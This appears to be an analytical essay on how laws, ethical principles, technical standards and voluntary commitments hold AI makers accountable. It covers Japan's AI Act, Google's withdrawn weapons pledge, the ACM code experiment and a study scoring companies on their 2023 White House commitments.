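# Laws and ethical standards as instruments of AI accountability

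## What makes a rule on AI binding and enforceable

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) set out how companies, public bodies and individuals may build, sell and use AI systems. Some of these rules are laws, but many are voluntary, such as statements of ethical principle, technical standards and promises that companies make to governments. Legislators and companies put forward both kinds as ways to hold the makers and users of AI to account. Whether a rule can do this depends only partly on whether it is a law. A statute may set no penalty for breaking it, and a court can enforce the terms of a voluntary document if they are written into a contract.

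### Laws, ethical standards and technical standards

A law, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, is a rule that a public authority makes and that everyone it covers must follow, whether or not they agreed to it. An ethical standard, such as a company's published principles or a professional code, states how people should build or use AI but has no legal force of its own. The AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, are an ethical standard. More than 40 countries have endorsed them, according to Marco Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, and no country faces a legal penalty for ignoring them.

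A technical standard sets out detailed requirements or guidance that experts have agreed on in a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2023 standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Compliance with a technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

The word "standard" has three senses. An auditor can do very little with an ethical standard such as "AI should be fair", but can go through a technical standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause. Lawyers also use "standard" for a legal duty stated in open-ended terms. They call "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" a rule and "do not drive recklessly" a standard, though both are law. "Open-ended duty" is a less ambiguous name for the lawyers' sense.

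People often call everything short of law "soft law". Pasqua defines it as norms, principles and guidelines that aim to influence behaviour but lack direct legal enforcement, and includes both ISO/IEC 42001 and the OECD's principles. Not every lawyer would classify ISO/IEC 42001 this way. In *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, Rochel (2022) asked which of 41 documents, mostly ethical guidelines on AI, count as soft law, and found that the answer depends on the theory of international law one starts from. Under some theories, only texts from states and international organisations qualify, while others include the work of expert groups, or any standard that matters in practice. For accountability, the label is less useful than the specific properties of each text.

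### Hard and soft law as a matter of degree

The best-known account of what makes a rule binding and enforceable comes from the study of treaties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes rules along three dimensions, which can vary independently. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. Hard law is high on all three dimensions, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers the wide range of rules that fall short of this.

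Most of the examples of these combinations come from outside AI. The ratings come from Abbott and colleagues, simplified to high and low.

| Rule | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant | High | High | High |
| The Sherman Act, the US antitrust law | High | Low | High |
| The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
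| The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Technical standards | Low | High | Low |

The Sherman Act's ban on "conspiracies in restraint of trade" is about as vague as a promise that "our AI will be fair". It works because courts have spent more than a century deciding what the words cover, so delegating interpretation to them makes up for the lack of precision. Abbott and colleagues, writing about states and treaties, point out that where no court or agency has that job, those governed by a vague rule usually end up interpreting it themselves. A company that publishes an ethical principle and alone decides whether it has kept to it is in the same position.

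A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues illustrate this in a footnote with a road where drivers normally do 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less. A sign reading "drive slowly" will bring them down to 40, while a limit of 55 changes nothing. Similarly, an AI rule can specify exactly which document a company must publish and still require very little of the company.

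Obligations within a single binding text can also vary in strength. The International Monetary Fund's founding treaty requires members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Abbott and colleagues call such duties hortatory and rate them as weak obligations at best.

"The Concept of Legalization" defines legalization by three features of a rule: obligation, precision and delegation. The definition deliberately excludes compliance, because including it would make it impossible to ask whether harder law produces more compliance. The three dimensions can therefore show that a rule is hard law on paper, but not that it is enforceable. A rule is enforceable when someone has the power, information and means to impose consequences on whoever breaks it. An agency with full legal powers but no way to detect breaches does not meet that test.

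### Accountability needs someone to answer to

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) narrows the word "accountability" to something whose presence or absence can be checked. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional association. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

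Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some consider reporting and debate sufficient. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The forum need not actually impose sanctions. Consequences need not be legal, and can include a ruined reputation or a forced resignation. The forum may also leave punishment to another body, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and relies on parliament to act on the findings.

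Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but the definition applies fairly easily to companies. Under it, transparency alone is not enough for accountability. A developer that posts a report on the risks of its newest model has informed the general public, which cannot summon the developer, question it or punish it. The report becomes part of an accountability relationship once a particular body has the job of reading it and can act on what it finds. Voluntary rules can also meet the definition, because Bovens allows an actor to impose the obligation on itself, for instance by submitting to a voluntary audit. A company's promise can therefore count, but it fails the test if there is no forum or if the company cannot face consequences.

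### A law without penalties and a guideline with teeth

Japan's AI Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is a clear example of a binding law that hardly anyone can enforce. Article 7 covers businesses that develop or provide AI products and services or use AI in their work. In the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), each business "is to endeavor" to become more efficient through AI and "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The Act has no fine for a business that refuses. The government draws up guidelines under Article 13. It also gathers information under Article 16, analyses cases in which misuse of AI infringed people's rights, and on that basis gives guidance and advice or takes "other necessary measures".

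Businesses' duty to cooperate under Japan's AI Promotion Act looks binding, although commentators have concluded otherwise. *APAC AI Monitor* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, calls the duties of businesses "non-binding, meaning that there are no penalties", but whether a duty is binding is a separate question from whether breaching it carries a penalty. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), makes the better argument that the duty to cooperate is one of reasonable effort, a common device in Japanese legislation. But FPF worked from a machine translation, and in the official one "endeavor" applies to efficiency and "must" applies to cooperation. The government's one-page summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, also says that businesses "shall cooperate". The duty is weak because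 nobody can tell in advance what cooperation requires and no authority can order it. On the three dimensions, it is close to the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer.

Publicity might still hurt a business. FPF cites Japanese press reports that the government could name offenders in serious cases, and the Chambers legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* interprets Article 16 as allowing this. The article does not mention naming offenders, so the power would have to come from its general wording. If the government has this power, Japanese companies face a consequence in Bovens's sense, and FPF thinks it could be a strong one in a business culture that prizes reputation. South Korea and the EU, by contrast, can fine companies. FPF gives the maximum fine as 30 million won (roughly $21,000) under South Korea's AI law, and €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act.

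By late 2026 the Japanese government was moving away from the model. A working group of the Cabinet Office began to review the law in October. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarised the minutes. Members observed that the voluntary gathering of information under Article 16 works in some areas and fails in others, and one view was that it may be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another member pointed out that the article presupposes that an infringement has already happened, so it is unclear whether the government could ask for a report when harm is only likely.

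On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill to amend the Act. According to Tuoi Tre News's *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and AI operators to report serious incidents. The government could issue recommendations and orders, and punish those who disobey an order. The government had yet to submit the bill to parliament. An earlier outline from the working group limited penalties to businesses that fail to report or that defy an order, and extended the rules to foreign firms, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). Under that outline, a company that neglected its safety measures would face no penalty unless the government noticed the neglect and issued an order that the company then defied.

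Japan also has rules that are much more specific than "must cooperate" but not binding. *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* (Japan Today, August 2026) described draft guidelines that ask operators of generative AI to disclose how they collect their training data. The government has since adopted the guidelines, and *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reported that the public was sceptical because the guidelines are not binding.

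A guideline can still become binding, usually through a contract. Japan's agriculture ministry has issued guidelines on contracts for AI and farm data, which protect farmers' know-how. The guidelines are not law, but when farmers or cooperatives buy smart farming equipment with a government subsidy, the service contract has to comply with them, as Tsugihiro Okada and Fumiya Igarashi of the law firm Baker McKenzie explain. Once both sides have signed terms that follow the guidelines, a farmer whose supplier misuses the data can sue for breach under ordinary contract law. Similarly, if a hospital buys diagnostic software on condition that the vendor follows ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor owes the hospital a duty that a court can enforce, although the standard remains voluntary for everyone else. But a patient who is not a party to the contract will generally have no claim under it, and the hospital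 may prefer not to sue.

### Certification, accreditation and conformity assessment

Buyers and regulators can rarely inspect an AI system themselves, so they rely on outside checks. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that an organisation, product or person meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent to certify. Without it, customers have only the certifier's word that it is competent. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the product, the law may let the provider carry out the assessment alone or may require an outside assessor, which in the EU is a "notified body" designated by a member state. A company whose AI management is certified by an accredited body may therefore still need a conformity assessment for a particular product, because the certificate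 does not show that the product meets legal requirements.

### Five questions to ask of any rule

Put together, the work on legalization and on accountability yields five questions that apply equally to a statute, a standard and a promise:

1. Whom does the rule bind?
2. How precise is the duty?
3. Who can see a breach?
4. Who may act on a breach?
5. What follows for the one who commits it?

The first two questions are based on obligation and precision, and the fourth on delegation. The third and fifth come from Bovens. A forum cannot judge an actor's conduct without information about it, and its judgement is only an opinion unless it has consequences for the actor.

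A company that sells software for screening job applicants might announce that "our AI will be fair". A statute might require every such company to publish an annual bias audit of its software, and let a labour agency fine those that do not.

| | "Our AI will be fair" | Duty to publish a yearly bias audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom does it bind? | The company, in its own eyes, until it changes the text | Every company that the statute covers |
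| How precise is the duty? | No measure of fairness, no threshold, no date | One public document every year |
| Who can see a breach? | Staff with access to the software's results | Anyone, if the audit is missing; few people, if it is a poor one |
| Who may act? | The company's management | The labour agency |
| What follows? | Bad press, perhaps a lost customer | A fine |

The statute does better than the principle on every point, but it enforces only publication. A company whose audit shows that its software rejects women twice as often as men complies with the statute by publishing that result, and the agency can't fine it unless some other law forbids the discrimination itself. The principle is vague, but it does address fairness.

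A rule can move from one column towards the other. If an employer writes the promise into its purchase contract, with a named measure of fairness and a maximum gap between groups, the promise becomes precise and the employer can sue over it. If the labour agency has no staff to check who has published, the statute moves towards the left-hand column, even though its wording is the same. New York City has a real law of this type for hiring tools, and companies have published many principles like the invented one.

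## Ethics principles and professional codes

In the second half of the 2010s, companies, governments, universities and non-profit groups published a growing number of lists of ethical principles for AI, with promises such as making AI fair. The main professional society for computing also updated its code of ethics.

### The wave of AI principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, compared 84 sets of ethics guidelines. No single catalogue existed, so they searched four online lists and the web, and checked for new documents until April 2019. Companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18, and 88% had appeared after 2016. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

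The documents largely agree on the names of the principles but not on what they mean. Those that call for responsibility rarely define it, and they disagree about whether it lies with developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. On transparency, data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while companies tended to propose technical solutions. An audit lets an outsider judge the company, whereas a company can run a technical tool itself and keep the results private. Some principles also conflict. For example, developers may need larger and more varied datasets to make a system less biased, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their personal data.

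The word "privacy" can even cover opposite policies. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from an earlier comparison, in which a 2018 Chinese white paper accepted that AI may gather more information about people than they have consented to, while an Indian strategy paper called for the public to understand AI well enough to give real consent. The team's own review of 200 documents from 37 countries found that most were generic about practice and not binding. The wording has continued to converge. *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations* (Qiu and Cheng, 2026) found an emerging consensus on safety, fairness and "human-centric" AI across 47 international documents.

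It is often unclear whom these texts bind. Of the 84 documents in the 2019 comparison, 24 addressed the issuer's own members, staff or similar groups, 27 addressed several groups at once, and 13 named no audience. Jobin and colleagues concluded that it was also unclear who should enforce the documents.

### How many programmes mention enforcement

Principles are only one kind of soft law. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University describe their database of 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019 in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. They searched worldwide for programmes on the governance or management of AI and labelled each with up to 107 variables and themes. *Soft law 2.0*, a post about the project on the OECD's AI website, sorts the programmes by type.

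| Type of programme | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations and strategies | 344 | 54% |
| Principles | 158 | 25% |
| Standards | 60 | 9% |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 | 4% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3% |
| Certification or voluntary programmes | 16 | 3% |
| Voluntary moratoriums or bans | 12 | 2% |

About 30% of the programmes publicly mention a mechanism for enforcement or implementation, according to Brookings. That share probably overstates how many have real enforcement, because the database counts staff training, a dedicated budget, an internal committee and senior executives' commitment as mechanisms, along with third-party verification. Only third-party verification comes close to a forum in Bovens's sense. But some of the remaining 70% have little to enforce. For example, a national AI strategy that recommends more research funding contains nothing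 a company could breach.

### The comparison with medicine

Ethical principles are most respected in medicine, and AI guidelines have settled on a set similar to the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice). Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that this resemblance makes AI principles seem more credible than they are. AI development lacks four things that support principles in medicine: a common aim, a professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

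Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and they owe patients fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and companies owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. One objection is that hospitals also have to balance their books and that private companies develop many treatments. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops medical institutions from putting profit ahead of patients. This is a fair reply, but it relies on law rather than shared aims. If regulation protects patients from a hospital's commercial interests, it could also protect people from an AI company's, whether or not developers share their aims.

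The historical argument rests partly on AI being a younger field than medicine. Doctors had centuries to work out what good practice is, and they often learned from disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the US National Research Act of 1974 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. In the American case, principles developed alongside a statute. AI developers may learn in the same way. The breadth of AI work is a more lasting difference. Developers come from many disciplines and build systems for criminal sentencing, insurance and much else, often without seeing how those systems affect people. Principles broad enough to cover all this work tend to be too vague to guide it.

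Even a principle that everyone accepts, such as fairness, has to be turned into a specific requirement before anyone can follow it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A screening tool that passes exactly the qualified applicants treats equally qualified people alike, but passes men one and a half times as often as women. A tool that passes 50 of each must reject at least ten qualified men and pass at least ten unqualified women. A company could call either tool fair. Mittelstadt points out that consensus on a principle does not extend to the requirements people derive from it, so each choice of requirement needs its own justification.

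Medicine deals with such questions through ethics committees, hospital policies and precedents from earlier cases. In 2019, most experience with methods for building values into software came from universities, where researchers face less commercial pressure. This contrast between medicine and AI is now more outdated than the others, because standards bodies have since published detailed AI standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. But a company that follows a procedure for managing fairness must still decide which kind of fairness to choose.

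The lack of accountability is the most serious of the four gaps. A doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose the licence to practise, and an injured patient can sue for malpractice. The two largest professional associations in computing, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), can at most expel a member. In most countries, an expelled member can keep writing software because the work requires no licence. Mittelstadt makes an exception for risks that data protection law already covers, and laws against discrimination also apply to many uses of AI. However, a company that breaks its own AI principles without breaking any of these laws usually faces no legal penalty.

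Mittelstadt's remedies include licensing developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. He also argues that AI ethics should focus more on organisations than on individuals, since developers can do only what their employers allow. Licensing would only partly address this problem. It would give engineers a strong reason to refuse an improper order, but the company would still decide which systems to build and sell.

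### An experiment on the ACM code

The claim that principles cannot guarantee good conduct is modest, and it would be true of medicine too. It is harder to say whether a code has any effect at all. The ACM adopted its first code of ethics in 1972. The current version, revised in 2018 for the first time since 1992, is meant to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects such decisions.

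The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. For each of 11 short scenarios, participants then chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Most of the scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum. One resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test.

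The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. Judging by the counts, in the scenario based on Dieselgate, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have built the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. The control group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no prompt. With about 50 professionals in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference on a single scenario only if it was roughly 27 percentage points or larger. Some scenarios left almost no room for improvement. In one about taking an employer's data home on a personal drive, 32 of the 34 students in the control group already chose to stay late at work instead. Participants also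 described what they would do in an imaginary job, which may differ from what they would do in a real one.

Above all, McNamara and colleagues tested the code as advice that participants could ignore without penalty, so we can infer little from their result about a code that an employer enforces. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, though several found fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that the mere existence of a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that a code does have an effect when an organisation builds it into its culture and actively enforces it.

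None of the 19 students in the experiment who recognised the Volkswagen story would have built the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known scandals might influence developers more than codes do. That may be so, but students who follow such news may also differ from their classmates in other ways. Awareness was not enough at Volkswagen itself, where engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities.

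### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced seven principles for the company's work on AI. Staff had been protesting against a contract with the Pentagon, which Google then decided not to renew. Google also listed four kinds of AI application that it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". The ban on weapons was unusually precise for an ethical principle, though Google added that it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

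The pledge had some effect while it lasted. In October 2018, Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. In February 2025, Google removed the entire list of applications it would not pursue. The revised principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security.

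Several groups could object, but none could stop the change. Google's staff had the most influence, as they had shown in 2018. Mittelstadt considered their protests "some cause for hope", but warned that people who put the public interest before their company often suffer serious personal consequences. Customers could switch to another provider, but would have had a legal claim only if their contracts included the pledge. Shareholders could propose a resolution, but the founders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, hold a majority of the votes. People whom a foreign army or police force might watch with Google's technology had no formal way to be heard.

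Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that governments can indirectly enforce voluntary promises through laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. If Google had secretly built weapons while telling the public that it did not, the US Federal Trade Commission might have had a case, at least if the claim had misled consumers. But these laws do not generally oblige a company to keep an ethical principle for ever, because a company that openly withdraws a promise is no longer deceiving anyone about what it will do next.

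In 2019 Google tried to create something like a forum by setting up an outside advisory council on AI, but it dissolved the council within two weeks after protests over its membership. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who was involved in the council, counts it in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026) among many initiatives that failed to change behavior at the top of technology companies. To hold the company to account, even a lasting council would have needed the power to block a change to the principles, or at least to demand a public explanation for it.

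### Ethics washing and the slowness of law

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical language used mainly to improve a company's image or avoid regulation. Ben Wagner made the second criticism in the title of his 2018 chapter, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. In 2019, Floridi distinguished several forms of ethics washing, including "ethics shopping" (choosing principles that fit what one already does), "ethics bluewashing" (exaggerating how ethical one is), and "ethics lobbying" (using ethics to delay or avoid legislation).

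Ethics washing is hard to prove because a sincere statement without enforcement looks the same as a cynical one. Corporate image-making also cannot explain all ethics programmes, since public bodies created more than a third of those in Gutierrez and Marchant's database. Mittelstadt offers a version of the criticism that applies even if everyone involved means well. Signing up to a vague code requires nothing of a developer and immediately improves its reputation, and such declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate.

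Marchant accepts much of the criticism and concedes that companies sometimes use soft law for "whitewashing". He defends soft law on the grounds that technologies such as AI develop faster than legislatures and agencies can respond, which is known as the "pacing problem". AI also cuts across industries and the remits of different agencies, and in 2019 many of its risks fell outside any regulator's jurisdiction. Organisations can adopt and revise soft law quickly, and apply it across borders. In a later essay for the Carnegie Council, *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant gives the example of nanotechnology. Fifteen years after some experts had insisted that only hard law could govern it, the United States still had no law specific to it.

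In January 2019, Marchant predicted that comprehensive regulation of AI would not arrive for some time. The prediction held for about five years, until the EU passed its AI Act. But the pacing problem mainly affects precise laws. The UK House of Lords, whose 2018 report Marchant cites in support, heard evidence that "overly prescriptive or specific legislation struggles to keep pace". An open-ended duty that courts interpret, like the one in the Sherman Act, remains applicable for much longer. A company can also quickly drop a rule that it was able to adopt quickly, as Google did.

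A better argument for soft law is that it can be enforced indirectly. Leading journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists show that they followed agreed standards, which gives those standards force although no law imposes them. Marchant suggests that insurers, funders and business partners could do the same for AI, for example by requiring certification. Courts might also hold a company liable for damage if it ignored principles that its industry generally follows. In an essay for the Carnegie Council, Marchant admits that AI is a harder case than most, because following some guidelines would mean giving up profitable practices such as manipulating users.

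### Soft law that leads to law, and soft law that replaces it

Another defence of soft law is that it can serve as a first draft of law. The House of Lords recommended a voluntary AI code that might later become the basis for a statute. Floridi agrees that this happens, and calls soft law that moves towards binding rules "iterative". Decades of non-binding frameworks preceded the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The AI Act drew on principles from AI4People, a project Floridi led, and from a European Commission expert group of which he was a member.

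"Substitutive" soft law replaces enforcement and leads to nothing further. In Floridi's view, most international AI governance is substitutive, and each new declaration makes the next one less credible. People stop responding to warnings, even though the dangers are real, because they have learned that no action will follow. The public may still assume that someone is in charge, while campaigners spend their limited time drafting principles and politicians answer calls for legislation by pointing to the latest declaration.

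Floridi proposes four signs that a text is iterative:

- It has an expiry date or a review mechanism.
- It describes itself as preparation for a binding rule, with a timeline.
- It gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors.
- It requires some monitoring or reporting.

A text with none of these is "almost certainly substitutive". Floridi puts the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi in this category, along with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The OECD's AI Principles are a partial exception, because the OECD has a peer review system and EU legislators drew on the principles for the AI Act.

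The OECD example also shows a weakness in the test. Floridi calls the four signs necessary for the transition to binding law, yet attributes the OECD's success to an existing review system and an EU legislature able to turn principles into law. Whether a text leads to law may therefore depend less on its wording than on whether a legislature wants to use it, which is hard to know when the text is being drafted.

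The evidence that audiences tire of declarations is also indirect. It comes mainly from research on warnings, such as tornado alerts, that people learn to ignore. Floridi adds examples of harm in countries that had adopted AI ethics principles, but the timing fits poorly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully averaged people's incomes to claim back welfare payments, began in 2016, and Australia's ethics framework was still a discussion paper in 2019. International principles have also led to at least one binding agreement, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, although its enforcement provisions are weak.

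The test works better on company principles. Google's 2018 pledge bound an identifiable actor, Google, but had no expiry date, no link to future legislation and no duty to report to anyone outside the company. Google also made the pledge to the public, whereas AI companies' 2023 commitments to the White House were at least made to a government.

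## The 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden administration. The White House announced eight more signatories in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

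### What the companies promised

In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertake to:

1. test models through internal and external "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training (anyone who copies them has the model);
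4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by paying bounties;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI generated a sound or image;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, their limitations and their appropriate uses;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

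Parts of the text are fairly precise. Companies have to limit access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs require it, and publish a report for every significant new model release within scope. But many of the commitments only state a direction, with verbs such as "work toward", "invest in" and "prioritize". The text sets no deadlines and no minimum amount of testing or spending, so a company can meet the commitment to invest in security by spending slightly more on it.

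The scope was also narrow. The July commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so they covered no product available at the time. For the second round, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. Under the July threshold, companies well behind the leaders would have promised very little.

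The commitments appoint nobody to check whether the companies kept their word, and they include no regular report to the government and no penalty. The "forum or mechanism" they mention is for companies to develop shared standards and exchange information. It has no role in judging its members, so it is not a forum in Bovens's sense.

### From a vague sentence to a yes-or-no question

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first comprehensive check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what the companies themselves had published up to 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

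The seventh commitment shows how much interpretation this took. In one sentence, companies "commit generally" to five things. The researchers turned the first four into indicators and left out the fifth, a promise to work proactively to manage the risks of AI. They then had to decide what would count as evidence for each indicator.

| Words in the commitment | What a company had to show | Companies that passed |
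| --- | --- | --- |
| "empowering trust and safety teams" | A named team with enough resources and authority to address risks | 2 |
| "advancing AI safety research" | Research on safety, or tools for safeguards and safety tests | 12 |
| "advancing privacy" | Measures to reduce privacy risks in generated text or stored user data | 10 |
| "protecting children" | Work with child protection groups against sexual abuse material, or tools that reduce such misuse of AI | 11 |

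These criteria are reasonable, but the White House did not write them, and a company could fairly object to some of the results. Adobe got no point for safety research because the researchers did not count its work on AI fairness, although the commitment's title includes avoiding harmful bias. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection groups. The researchers note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they gave credit for constructive steps even if a company also acted against the commitment.

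The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the combinations. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, but two people who each passed about half the combinations at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments. A company can hardly know in advance what it has to do if two researchers reading the same documents often disagree about whether it has kept a promise.

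### How the companies scored

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The other ten companies scored 53% or less, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
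| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for weight security come from an inconsistency in the study. The abstract gives an average of 17% and says that 11 companies scored zero, and the introduction lists Palantir among them. But the detailed tables give Palantir full marks by default because it does not appear to develop frontier models. That raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies with zero. Security was the weakest area under either figure, and no company scored more than two out of three points except by default.

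Watermarking ranked first partly because eight of the 16 companies make no audio or image models and so received all four points by default. Excluding those companies from the four watermarking questions lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%. Palantir received half of its 14 points by default.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, which explains only about a fifth of the gap. The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, but this is nearly the same finding, since all six members signed in July. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the association, scored 37%. A company's size and resources probably matter more than when it signed.

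Even the US government, which received the commitments, seems to have learned little from them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, both for agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

### What a zero means

The study's main limitation is that it measures disclosure, so a company could keep a commitment and still score zero if it published nothing about it. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent protection for its weights, for example, might have kept the details private to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company met each security indicator, so others could probably disclose more without much risk. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the public cannot tell whether companies kept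 their promises, but weak evidence that companies broke them.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because the study doesn't compare what each company did before and after it signed, or compare the signers with similar companies that didn't sign. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, for example, but they would want to advertise those anyway.

Several companies published accounts of how they had kept the commitments, but the researchers did not always agree. Meta counted the public release of information about its models as information sharing. Salesforce cited a bounty programme but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems. There was nobody to settle such disputes, so each company could declare itself compliant.

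The study makes three recommendations for future commitments:

- They should be precise about the goal and about what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- They should fit each company's role. It makes little sense to ask a company that mostly does not develop models to secure model weights.
- They should allow the public to verify them, for example through a report six months after signing that lists what the company did for each promise and what it changed.

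Verification matters most, because a precise promise is of little use if no one can check whether the company keeps it. Public reports are a poor way to verify the security of model weights, because a full description could help an attacker. Confidential inspections would work better, but they would require the government to appoint an inspector, which it did not do in 2023.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

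The law that might have applied if Google had secretly broken its pledge on weapons is section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception:

- There is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
- It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
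- It is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

The agency does not have to show that anyone was deceived. It presumes that explicit claims are material and also treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material.

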